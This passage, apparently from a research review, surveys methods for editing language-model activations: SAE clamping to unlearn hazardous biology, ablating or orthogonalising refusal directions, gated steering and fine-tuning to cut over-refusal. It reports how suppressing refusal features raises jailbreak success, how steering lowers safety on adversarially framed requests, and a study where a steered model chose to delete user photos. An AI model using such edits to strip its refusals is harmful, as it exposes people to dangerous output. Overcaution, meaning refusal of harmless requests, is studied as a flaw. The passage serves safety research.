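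The clamp therefore probably causes most of the lost ability, while both the feature and the constant clamp contribute to over-refusal. Smaller clamps can still be useful. Clamping both of Phi-3's refusal features to 4 reduced the success rate of attacks that add an optimised string of text to a harmful prompt from 53.8% to 13.0%. MMLU accuracy fell by 3 points, and GSM8K accuracy rose by 2. These attacks may work partly by suppressing refusal features, in which case a small clamp would restore the suppressed activity.

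O'Brien and colleagues also tried steering only when a separate classifier flagged the prompt as unsafe. This avoided much of the damage, but refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose by 28 points instead of 38 because the classifier missed some of those prompts. The classifier came from WildGuard's developers, so it may miss more unsafe prompts from other sources.

### Suppressing hazardous biology

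Removing a concept with SAE features has the opposite problem, because the most direct edit may do nothing. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma chatbots. They tested the models on the 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which cover topics such as bioterrorism and virus engineering. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the answers. For the older model, gemma-2b-it, this left 172 questions.

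They examined one feature in detail, number 9163 in gemma-2b-it. It was active on text about evolution, mutations and natural selection. The test question asked why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats that live near people, and the feature was active mainly on the correct answer, A. The researchers changed the feature's value only on tokens where it was already active:

| Feature value after the edit | Effect on the answer |
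|---|---|
| 0 | No noticeable change, with A still above 99% |
| 0 to −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | Probability moves from A to C |
| About −18 to −20 | C above 99% |

The feature's highest natural value on the WMDP questions was 10.88. Setting that value to zero subtracts 10.88 units of the decoder direction, while setting it to −20 subtracts 30.88, nearly three times as much. Negative clamping therefore removes the feature and also pushes the activation in the opposite direction. That push could outweigh evidence for the correct answer that other features still carry, so the knowledge may remain even when the answer changes.

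The edited model's confidence supports this interpretation. We would expect a model that had lost the knowledge to guess, but this one became almost certain of a wrong answer. The edit made it answer incorrectly in 19 of the 24 possible orders of the answer choices, and for other features and questions the number ranged from 2 to 24. Farrell and colleagues also note that their method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the original knowledge is still there.

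The researchers tested whether the decoder directions mattered by keeping the original features as triggers but pushing the activations along the directions of randomly chosen features. In the newer model, gemma-2-2b-it, this greatly weakened the unlearning and disrupted ordinary text more. In gemma-2b-it, random directions worked as well as the biology ones. It seems that the encoder there detected biology and any large push could spoil the answer. If so, the feature's label describes when the damage occurs, not what the edit removes.

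Farrell and colleagues compared SAE edits of 10 to 50 features with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text while preserving them on Wikipedia text. At similar levels of unlearning, the SAE edits hurt the model's performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but seemed to disrupt its prediction of web text less. The researchers conclude that the SAE method's side effects are similar to RMU's or larger.

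Those side effects probably understate how much harmless knowledge the edits remove. The unrelated questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, but not ordinary biology, where damage is most likely. Feature 9163, for example, responds to natural selection, a standard topic in school biology. An edit that stopped the model from answering harmless questions about evolution could still have done well on this test.

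### Clamping only on a trigger

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* that better rules for when to clamp can make SAEs competitive with RMU. They looked for features that were common in hazardous biology text and rare in safe biology text, whereas Farrell and colleagues had used general Wikipedia text for the comparison. Using safe biology text should help to separate hazard from biology. Their first method, Clamp Prime, clamps a selected feature to a large negative value only when it exceeds a small threshold. Their second, Refusal Clamp, instead clamps a single feature labelled as refusal to a large negative value when any selected feature exceeds the threshold.

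They tested both methods on Gemma 2 2B, before any chat training. *Retention* is the share of the model's above-chance MMLU accuracy that survived the edit:

| Method | Accuracy on hazardous biology | MMLU accuracy | MMLU retention | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.6% | 57.1% | 1.00 | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.93 | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.88 | 0.823 |

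Refusal Clamp reduced accuracy on hazardous questions almost to the 25% expected from guessing. It also had the best combined score, which multiplies retention by the share of hazardous knowledge removed. But its lead over RMU was only 0.016, and it lost 12% of the useful knowledge while RMU lost none, so someone who cared more about harmless questions would prefer RMU. The table shows the best settings found for each method, and the lead is small enough that reporting results this way could have affected the ranking.

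The safe questions again covered history, geography, human ageing and computer science. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison slightly favours the SAE methods on subjects close to biology, because they used safe biology text to select features but trained RMU to preserve only Wikipedia text. The results support the claim that conditional clamping improves on the earlier SAE method, but they don't show that it separates hazardous biology from the rest of biology.

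Refusal Clamp also shows that a feature's label can explain little about why an edit works. Clamping the refusal feature to −500 lowered accuracy, and in a small test with an adversarial prompt the model produced gibberish. If the label described the feature's effect, such a large negative clamp should have made refusals less likely. A likely explanation is that the biology features detect a suspicious question and the extreme clamp then disrupts the model's processing. That may prevent a harmful answer, but it doesn't remove the concept from the model.

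### Why removing one feature can understate its role

Clamping a feature to zero often has little effect even when the feature contributes to the behaviour. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Are My Names* that split or redundant features can sustain a behaviour after one is removed, so removing a feature understates its role. They therefore tested features by steering in both directions. In Gemma 3 4B, they identified two features that move the model between its usual assistant voice and immersed role-play or storytelling. Pushing either down brought the assistant's voice back, and pushing both down had the strongest effect.

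The same redundancy appears in a simpler task. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines how GPT-2, a small language model, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the correct name. The study found SAE features that were active for particular names, and ablating one reduced the model's preference for that name. But the model did not need these features to answer correctly, since it was still right on 98% of prompts when 15 of them were ablated together.

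Removing a feature usually has little effect unless the feature is closely tied to the output being measured. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared features of Gemma 2 2B that are active on a single token, such as "et" in "et al.", with other features that had similar activation values in the same places. Removing a single-token feature did more damage to the model's output for the token than removing a comparison feature, which left it almost unchanged. How much the model depended on single-token features varied between two families of SAE. If removing a feature has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that its label is wrong, and the result may not hold for another SAE.

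Karvonen and colleagues distinguish steering features from setting them to zero. Steering a few features can change behaviour even when many others also carry the concept, but zeroing removes the concept's influence only if the researcher has found all of them. Farrell and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since zeroing feature 9163 failed and a negative clamp succeeded. Splitting, absorption and dependence on the seed all make it hard to find every relevant feature. Negative clamping works without a complete list, but the stronger push is more likely to cause damage.

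Goyal and colleagues found the same trade-off with toxicity. They identified toxicity features by running a list of profane and derogatory words through SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, then checking the features' labels by hand. Setting the features to zero lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma, with only a moderate effect on fluency. Steering against a feature lowered toxicity much more, almost to zero in GPT-2 at the highest strengths.

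At those strengths, however, GPT-2 produced almost nothing but incoherent text. A toxicity classifier rates gibberish as non-toxic as long as it contains no insults, so the low toxicity score was partly a result of the incoherence. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the problem either. Even at the highest strength, GPT-2's accuracy fell by at most about 6% on any of seven tests. Such tests usually compare the probabilities of a few fixed answers, so a model can do well on them without being able to write a sentence. Phi-3 Mini, by contrast, remained broadly coherent while its benchmark accuracy collapsed.

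Gemma did much better, with steering reducing its average toxicity to 0.11, mostly without making its text less fluent. The two models differ in both size and type of SAE, so the experiment doesn't show which difference explains Gemma's better result. The features also came from a list of offensive words, and Goyal and colleagues did not test hate expressed politely, so the remaining harm could be greater than the toxicity scores reflect.

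### Predicting side effects before an edit

If features differ so much in the damage they cause, a researcher would benefit from knowing which ones to avoid before running many experiments. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict this from properties that require no steering. For small edits, calculus suggests where side effects come from. If φⱼ(h) is the value of feature j in a later layer, adding αd to the activation changes that value by approximately:

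α ∇φⱼ(h)·d

The gradient ∇φⱼ(h) is the direction in which feature j is most sensitive. A decoder direction d that overlaps with many such directions will disturb many later features. Duan therefore measured how crowded each feature's decoder direction was, how often the feature was active together with others, and how broadly its direction affected the output words. Duan also collected statistics on the feature's own activity.

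Duan tested 300 features in each of four language models by adding each feature's decoder direction, with a strength of 1, at the last token of varied texts. Duan measured two properties. *Stability* is how consistently the edit moved the model's output in the same direction across texts. *Collateral spread* is how many features in a later layer changed noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

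The advance measurements predicted both properties better than the frequency or strength of a feature's activity alone. The most useful measurement in GPT-2 Small was the crowding of decoder directions, while in Pythia 70M the effect on output words best predicted collateral spread. In Gemma 2 2B the predictions were weaker, and they overlapped more with the strength of a feature's activity.

Duan then used the predictions to choose features and tested them on new texts:

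| Model | Did the features predicted to be clean have better effects? |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Yes, on both stability and collateral spread |
| Pythia 70M | Yes on stability, but not reliably on collateral spread |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes on collateral spread, but not on stability |
| Gemma 2 2B | Partly, and only on collateral spread |

In Llama, the predictions still worked with an SAE four times as large, but using them to choose features helped less consistently. The method may therefore transfer to new models, but researchers would have to refit and recheck the predictor for each combination of model and SAE.

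Screening of this kind could reduce over-removal by excluding features that disturb many others. It may be less reliable for strong clamps like those in Phi-3 Mini, because the formula holds only for small edits. Collateral spread also measures changes in SAE features, not refusals of harmless requests or lost knowledge. A feature can even have a stable, well-contained effect on the wrong concept. For example, a feature that cleanly controls the word "bomb" would score highly on Duan's predictor, although it would be a poor proxy for violence.

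## Methods that try to spare harmless behaviour

Ablating the refusal direction makes a model answer the question about killing a Python process, but it also makes the model answer requests it should refuse. Researchers have tried to remove only the mistaken refusals by refining the direction, by editing only some inputs and by retraining the model. The affine edit that restores the harmless average does not solve this problem, because it changes the zero point but leaves the direction unchanged.

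### Subtracting the true-refusal direction

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, estimated a separate *false-refusal direction* for mistaken refusals:

f = mean(h | harmless but looks harmful) − mean(h | ordinary harmless)

This direction overlaps with the usual refusal direction t, which they use as the *true-refusal direction*, so ablating f also weakens correct refusals. Wang and colleagues therefore scale t to length one, subtract f's projection on it, and ablate what remains:

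f′ = f − λ(f·t)t

With λ = 1, this is *orthogonalisation*. The new direction f′ is perpendicular to t, so ablating it leaves every activation's component along t unchanged.

Suppose t = (1, 0) and f = (0.6, 0.8), with a harmful request at t and a harmless request that looks harmful at f. Ablating f would move the harmful request to (0.64, −0.48), which removes 36% of its squared length. Orthogonalising f against t gives f′ = (0, 0.8), and ablating f′ leaves the harmful request unchanged. The harmless request moves to (0.6, 0). It keeps its full component along t, so the model may still refuse it.

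In Llama 2 7B, the subtraction made a large difference. OR-Bench-Hard is a difficult set of harmless prompts that look harmful:

| Direction ablated | Harmful requests answered | OR-Bench-Hard prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| True-refusal direction | 93.0% | 100% |
| False-refusal direction | 46.1% | 100% |
| Orthogonalised false-refusal direction | 3.1% | 65.6% |

Ablating f′ in five Gemma and Llama models raised their answer rate on OR-Bench-Hard by 13 to 51 percentage points. Their answer rate on a separate set of 100 harmful requests rose by at most 2 points, and their general benchmark scores changed by about a point or less. However, the examples for f also came from OR-Bench-Hard. On OKTest, a different set of harmless questions with alarming words, the answer rate rose by at most 6 points and fell slightly for two of the models. The direction therefore seems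 to depend partly on the kind of prompt in OR-Bench-Hard.

Lowering λ subtracts less of the projection and removes more refusals of harmless requests. With λ = 1, Llama 2 7B refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. With λ = 0.8 it warned that this could harm the fish's health, and with λ = 0.6 it gave the instructions. Lower values also made most of the models answer harmful requests more often.

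Orthogonalisation corrects the measured overlap between f and t, but errors in either estimate carry over to the result. Suppose the actual true-refusal direction is still (1, 0), but the researcher estimates it as (0.8, 0.6). Orthogonalising f = (0.6, 0.8) against that estimate gives (−0.6, 0.8) after scaling. Ablating this direction moves the harmful request from (1, 0) to (0.64, 0.48), so the request loses 36% of its squared length, the same as if the researcher had ablated f itself.

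The subtraction can also magnify an error in f. If f and the estimated t have a cosine of 0.96, as in this example, the subtraction leaves only about 8% of f's squared length. An error perpendicular to t that made up 1% of f's squared length then makes up 13% of what remains. With a cosine of 0.41, it would make up 1.2%.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, measured that lower cosine at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with somewhat different contrasts. They argue that over-refusal has no single direction. Their prompts asked for tasks such as translating a harmful-sounding sentence or judging its sentiment. The over-refused prompts lay close to answered prompts for the same task, and the direction from answered to refused prompts varied between tasks. If they are right, a false-refusal direction averaged over tasks would have a coverage error, like a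 direction averaged over fraud and weapons.

The evidence for this is limited because all 48 over-refusals in the main dataset came from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis. Maskey and colleagues also count every refusal of a normally harmless task as a mistake, although translating dangerous instructions can be harmful.

### Gates on whole inputs

A *gate* applies an edit only when a detector fires. Conditional clamping of SAE features and the threshold in Concept Removal Guidance both work this way. A gate can prevent damage to inputs that contain nothing to remove, but it does not correct the direction used when the detector fires.

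The detector is itself a proxy for harm. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful requests and fires on 5% of harmless ones, and the model refuses whenever the detector fires. If one request in a thousand is harmful, 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones. Even if the direction were perfect, the detector would miss 10 of these (residual harm) and fire on 4,995 harmless requests (over-removal).

Maskey and colleagues tested a task-based gate, their group's *SafeConstellations* (2026), which steers only on tasks prone to over-refusal. It was more selective than ablating the ordinary refusal direction, but it still removed more than half of the correct refusals. It reduced over-refusal from 55% to zero and correct refusals from 65% to 30%. Ablation reduced over-refusal to 25% and correct refusals to 20%.

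Cao, Yang and Zhao (2025), in *SCANS*, used a detector to choose between two opposite edits. It adds a positive reply such as "Sure" to the request and measures how the model's activations change. If the change resembles the average change for known harmful requests, SCANS adds the refusal direction, and otherwise it subtracts it:

h′ = h + σαr, where σ is 1 for requests judged harmful and −1 for the rest

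Missing a harmful request is worse with SCANS than with an ordinary gate, because SCANS then pushes the model towards answering it, while a closed gate would leave the model unchanged.

In Llama 2 7B, SCANS reduced refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 58% to 9.2%. It also reduced refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from 100% to 93.5%, so the model answered 13 of the 200 unsafe prompts. The model still refused 99.3% of held-out requests from AdvBench, which had supplied the detector's harmful examples. The detector apparently worked less well on XSTest's unsafe prompts, which share most of their words with safe ones.

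The benefit also depends on the model. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, applied SCANS to Gemma 7B. The share of safe prompts the model answered fell from 70% to 56% on XSTest but rose from 62% to 70% on OR-Bench-Hard.

### Gates on tokens and dimensions

A gate can also make a new decision at every token. Two such methods, CAST and DSAS, multiply the steering vector by a number g between 0 and 1 that depends on the current activation:

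h′ = h + αg(h)v

CAST sets g to 1 if the activation is sufficiently aligned with a condition direction, and to 0 otherwise. DSAS uses a probe's output, so the push grows with the probe's confidence.

*HARC* tests whether CAST makes models refuse more harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, CAST lowered the average success rate of four kinds of adversarially framed request only from 43.0% to 35.5%, while it raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 10.9% to 28.3%. Accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell from 74.4% to 58.0%. A closed gate leaves the model unchanged, so the gate must have opened on many ordinary maths questions to cause a drop that large. The effects were smaller in Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers ran CAST as a comparison for their own method, so they may not have used the best settings for it.

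*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds gates for the individual dimensions of an activation, which are the numbers that make up the vector. The first gate excludes dimensions that do not reliably differ between examples with and without the unwanted concept. With 700 examples of each kind, it keeps a dimension only if ranking the examples by its value separates the two kinds with a score below 0.39 or above 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

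The second gate checks the current value of each remaining dimension. It fits one normal distribution to the values from toxic examples and another to those from non-toxic ones, then steers the dimension only if its current value is more likely under the toxic distribution. Suppose a dimension averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on non-toxic text, with the same spread. The gate steers a value of 1.8 but leaves 0.5 unchanged. Without the gate, a push of −2 would move 0.5 to −1.5, which is further from both averages.

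Without steering, 6.52% of Gemma 3 4B's continuations were toxic. DSAS reduced this to 3.52%, and DSAS with the new gates reduced it to 0.48%, with strengths chosen to keep lost capability within the same limit. The gates also helped remove ordinary concepts such as football. CAST lowered the concept score in Gemma to 65% of its original value, and CAST with the gates lowered it to 49%. Most of the gain came from the second gate.

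These gates limit unnecessary changes to activations, so they probably reduce the damage from pushing activations outside their normal range. They help much less when the labels are confounded. If the toxic examples contain more African American English, dimensions that encode the dialect could pass the first gate, and the second gate would treat the dialect as a sign of toxicity. A classifier scored the results, and the tests for lost capability used Wikipedia text and multiple-choice questions, which would reveal little about damage to a dialect.

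### Training refusal to follow recognised harm

*HARC* ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together during fine-tuning. At selected layers, it measures p_harm, the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref, the matching cosine for refusal at a later template token. For a harmful request, the training loss includes:

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

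For harmful requests, the loss penalises the model if either cosine, p_harm or p_ref, is below a margin m. For harmless requests, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which penalises any positive cosine. The method applies the same losses to the model's answers, since a model may detect harm only once it has started writing. Other loss terms train explicit refusals and keep the model's predictions on harmless conversations close to those of the original model. Because training changes the activations, the method re-estimates the directions every 200 steps.

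In Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate of adversarially framed requests fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, and refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. Qwen 2.5 7B also improved on both measures, and general ability hardly changed in either model. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama on the same data reduced the success rate to 15.7% but raised refusals of safe prompts to 23.9%. That comparison does not isolate the effect of tying the directions together, because ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that preserves predictions on harmless conversations.

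The XSTest result is evidence that the harmfulness direction represents more than alarming words. If the direction mainly tracked words like "kill", tying refusal to it should have made the model refuse more safe XSTest prompts. But the method can only strengthen a harm signal the model already has. Llama represented one class of disguised requests much like harmless ones, and the success rate for that class fell only from 35% to 29%. Anyone with access to the weights can also undo the training by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples.

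### Training on harmless requests that look harmful

Chen and colleagues investigated why some over-refusal remains even when the training data includes correctly labelled examples of harmless but alarming requests. Refusals are repetitive, so training on different harmful requests changes the weights in similar ways, and these changes accumulate. In Llama 2 7B, the changes were more similar to those that would teach the model to refuse a harmless but alarming request than to those that would teach it to answer one.

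The effect of one training step shows why this matters. Let g_refuse and g_help be the gradients of the loss for refusing and for answering such a request, and let ḡ be the average gradient from harmful requests. A small step of size η along −ḡ changes the log-odds of refusing rather than answering by approximately:

η(g_refuse − g_help)·ḡ

If ḡ is more similar to g_refuse than to g_help, learning to refuse harmful requests also makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless request.

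The GOAL method finds the ten main directions of the gradients from harmful requests and removes those components from the gradients of harmless but alarming requests. A second loss pushes the model's final-layer representations of the two kinds of request apart. GOAL leaves the gradients from harmful requests unchanged to preserve safety, so they still push the model towards refusal, and the formula only partly explains why the method works.

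Chen and colleagues trained three models on 500 examples, including 100 harmless but alarming ones, and compared GOAL with other methods. None of the training examples came from OKTest. The safety scores are for JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests:

| Method | Gemma 7B: OKTest answered / safety | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% / 90% | 76% / 96% | 72% / 96% |
| SCANS | 56% / 89% | 98% / 94% | 94% / 98% |
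| Orthogonalised false-refusal direction | 78% / 87% | 90% / 95% | 87% / 95% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75% / 96% | 92% / 96% | 94% / 97% |
| GOAL | 87% / 97% | 97% / 96% | 97% / 97% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 examples produced much of the improvement, especially in the Llama models, which suggests that better-matched examples correct a large part of the problem. Removing the shared gradient components and separating the representations each helped further, and combining the two did best on every over-refusal test.

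Training models to refuse harmful requests also has drawbacks. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of doing this. No single method kept refusal from depending on a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and leaving the model's safety behaviour easy to correct with small edits.

### Three kinds of specificity

An evaluation of over-refusal can miss a loss of safety if it tests only plainly harmful requests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) therefore divide specificity into three kinds. *General specificity* means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. *Control specificity* means that it preserves closely related behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. *Robust specificity* means that it still preserves this related behaviour when the inputs change, for example through adversarial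 framing. They measure each kind as the steered model's score minus the unsteered model's.

They tested five methods of reducing over-refusal on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. The first adds a difference in means, and the second adds a probe's weight vector. The third, a *supervised steering vector*, is trained to make the desired answers more likely. The fourth, *ReFT-r1*, combines that training objective with a probe. The fifth is Wang and colleagues' orthogonalised ablation.

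For the four methods that add a vector, the main experiments included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of desired behaviour. Goyal and Daumé also chose steering strengths that made the models answer many harmless but alarming requests and few harmful ones. These precautions should have protected correct refusals. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show changes from the unsteered score, with safety measured by a classifier of harmful answers:

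| Method | PHTest answered | OR-Bench-Hard answered | MMLU | Safety, plainly harmful requests | Safety, adversarially framed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered score | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Difference in means | +0.08 | +0.15 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Linear probe | +0.10 | +0.32 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Supervised steering vector | +0.04 | −0.21 | −0.08 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
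| ReFT-r1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Orthogonalised ablation | +0.09 | +0.57 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

PHTest and OR-Bench-Hard both contain harmless prompts that look harmful, and the training examples came from PHTest. Over-refusal fell on both sets in all four models, except that the supervised steering vector made Llama 8B and Qwen answer fewer OR-Bench-Hard prompts. The methods mostly preserved general ability. The main exception was the supervised steering vector, which reduced Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 0.62 to 0.33.

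Safety on plainly harmful requests also mostly held. The largest drop was 0.10, with the linear probe in Llama 8B, and three methods reduced it by 0.07 or 0.08 in Llama 3B. But safety on adversarially framed requests fell with every method in every model. With a difference in means, Llama 8B's score dropped by 0.28 from 0.55, a loss of about half. The drops in the other models ranged from 0.05 to 0.18.

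Including refusals of harmful requests in the training examples did little to prevent this loss of safety. The difference in means lowered Llama 8B's safety on adversarially framed requests by 0.28 whether or not Goyal and Daumé included the refusals. For the supervised steering vector, including them reduced the drop from 0.32 to 0.19 but also reversed the vector's benefit on OR-Bench-Hard.

In a second case study, Goyal and Daumé found a similar pattern outside refusal. They steered models to trust a supplied text when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The steered models followed relevant texts more often and still answered well without any text, but irrelevant texts misled them more easily.

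### Whether a wrong direction explains the lost safety

Goyal and Daumé attribute the drop to where adversarially framed requests lie in activation space. In a two-dimensional projection of Qwen's activations at one layer, these requests lay much closer to harmless requests than plainly harmful ones did. A push that makes the model answer harmless requests would therefore also affect adversarially framed ones.

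Steering a model to refuse fewer harmless requests could also make it answer harmful ones, even with a perfect refusal direction. Suppose a model refuses when an activation's value along that direction exceeds 4. A plainly harmful request is at 6, while an adversarially framed harmful request and a harmless but alarming one are both at 4.5. Subtracting 1 from every value makes the model answer both requests at 4.5 and still refuse the plainly harmful one. A researcher who chose the steering strength by testing only plainly harmful requests would see no loss of safety and have no reason to reduce it.

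Proxy mismatch is therefore not needed to explain the drop for the four methods that add a vector, though it could make the drop larger. The orthogonalised ablation is stronger evidence of mismatch, because it should remove only mistaken refusals. In Llama 8B it lowered safety on adversarially framed requests by 0.25, so the direction it removed must also have contributed to correct refusals. The true-refusal direction, t, came from plainly harmful requests. If the model refuses disguised requests along a partly different direction, then t has a coverage error, and subtracting the projection on t would not protect those refusals.

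Entanglement could produce the same result if the model uses one internal signal of suspicion for both disguised harmful requests and harmless but alarming ones. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering towards various other behaviours raised the success rate of adversarial requests by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, depending on the behaviour, and attributes this to overlap between the steering vectors and the directions involved in refusal. That overlap could come from confounded examples or from the model's own representations, so the finding does not show which cause matters more.

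The overlap in Qwen may also be less complete than a two-dimensional picture of the last token suggests. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal at the last instruction token stayed strong for some kinds of adversarial request, and *HARC* reports that it can reappear while the model writes its answer. *HARC* used those signals in training and reduced both over-refusal and the success of adversarial requests in Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the largest drops in Goyal and Daumé's tests. Reducing over-refusal therefore doesn't have to reduce safety. However, *HARC* changed the model's weights, and a fixed edit to the original activations might not achieve the same result.

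## Tests of whether a direction stands for the concept

Every correction in the last section starts from an estimated direction, so a researcher needs a way to check what that direction represents. These are the four main tests, from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What passing it shows |
|---|---|
| The direction predicts the concept in new examples | The activations carry information about the concept, or about something that accompanies it |
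| Adding the direction produces the behaviour (*sufficiency*) | The direction can influence the behaviour |
| Removing the direction reduces the behaviour (*necessity*) | The model was relying on something along the direction |
| Related behaviours stay the same | The direction does not also control the other behaviours tested |

A direction can pass a later test and fail an earlier one, so no single test can replace the others.

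### Predicting a concept and producing it

AxBench compared the first two tests for 500 concepts, at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. For detection, Wu and colleagues measured how well each method ranked texts with a concept above texts without it, with a score of 0.5 equal to chance. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

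| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the difference in means detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means scored more than twice as high on steering. Choosing SAE features for better detection did not improve steering. Detection was fairly easy on this data, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 without using the model's activations.

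AxBench used the best strength it found for each method, so some methods may have disturbed the model more than others. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, removed this difference. They set the strength of each direction so that it changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They also tested a whole range of directions between a probe and the difference in means:

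r ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (difference in means)

The matrix Σ describes how activations vary within each group. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation, as a good probe does, while a large λ gives almost exactly the difference in means.

In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had detection scores of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But at equal side effects, the best truthfulness probe steered only 21–64% as strongly as the difference in means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was. A researcher who discards directions with mediocre detection scores may therefore discard the best one for steering.

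A probe can read parts of the network that have little effect on the output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) separated the components that contributed only to a probe's score from those that contributed only to the output. Ablating the first group collapsed the score but rarely changed the output. Ablating the second group changed the output every time and barely affected the score.

### Controls for adding a direction

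Adding a direction may change behaviour because of the length of the added vector and not because of the concept. Random directions of the same length control for this, but a few of them may not be enough. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) estimated a direction from sentences about painful situations and added it to a Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. They had already fine-tuned the model so that it wouldn't answer every question about its own state with a denial. The model then had to choose between two buttons, one of which was described as relieving its pain but making its next answer worse.

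The model chose that button in 25.0% of trials with the pain direction and 18.8% with ten random directions, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers tested 100 random directions, the pain direction was close to the median (26.5% compared with 24.4%). The pain direction differed much more clearly from random directions on four choices that involved deleting either the user's photos or the model's own weights. It led to deletion in 76–94% of trials, compared with 5–21% for a typical random direction. At most five of the 100 random directions matched it on any of these choices.

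Steering with a direction can have a large and specific effect that doesn't match the concept. A direction that acted like pain should make relief more attractive, but the steered model chose a free pain-relief button less often than the unsteered one (56% compared with 86%). Tagliabue and colleagues also asked the model which button was "better" and which was "worse". On 52% of prompts, the steered model named the harmful button both times. Like the reply inversion task for refusal, this check separates a change in judgement from a push towards particular answers. The direction clearly affects harmful choices, but these results don't show that it does so by representing pain.

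The *opposite-sign test* is another control. If a direction controls a behaviour, adding it and subtracting it should have opposite effects. Let E(α) be the change in behaviour after adding αr. The change has two parts:

directional part = [E(α) − E(−α)] / 2

shared part = [E(α) + E(−α)] / 2

For a small push of size α, the effect of moving along the concept is roughly proportional to α, so it cancels out of the shared part, which is the average effect of adding and subtracting the direction. General damage that grows with α² appears only in the shared part. Suppose 30% of a model's outputs are toxic without an edit, 12% after adding the direction and 8% after subtracting it. The directional part is (12 − 8)/2 = 2 percentage points and the shared part is (12 + 8)/2 − 30 = −20 points, so nearly all of the reduction from subtracting the direction also occurs when it is added.

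*Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in ProGen2, a language model that generates protein sequences. The researchers computed the difference in mean activations between toxins and non-toxic proteins, then added or ablated this direction at every layer. After either edit, a classifier labeled far fewer of the generated proteins as toxins. But the proteins also became less like natural ones, and another model predicted that they would fold less reliably. When the researchers edited one layer at a time, adding and ablating the direction had the expected opposite effects only in the final layers, 26 and 27.

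Fernández Burda and colleagues conclude that the edits disrupted generation in general. A linear probe could detect toxicity in the same model, so the model contained information about toxicity even though the direction did not control it. Both edits would have looked successful on the toxicity score alone, much as gibberish from GPT-2 scored as non-toxic.

However, ablation is not the exact opposite of addition. If an activation has a negative component along r, setting that component to zero moves it the same way as adding r, so a good direction could fail this version of the test. The researchers also tried the affine edit, which starts from the non-toxic average, and toxicity did not consistently rise or fall as they changed the edit's strength. Together with the loss of quality, this makes disruption the most likely explanation.

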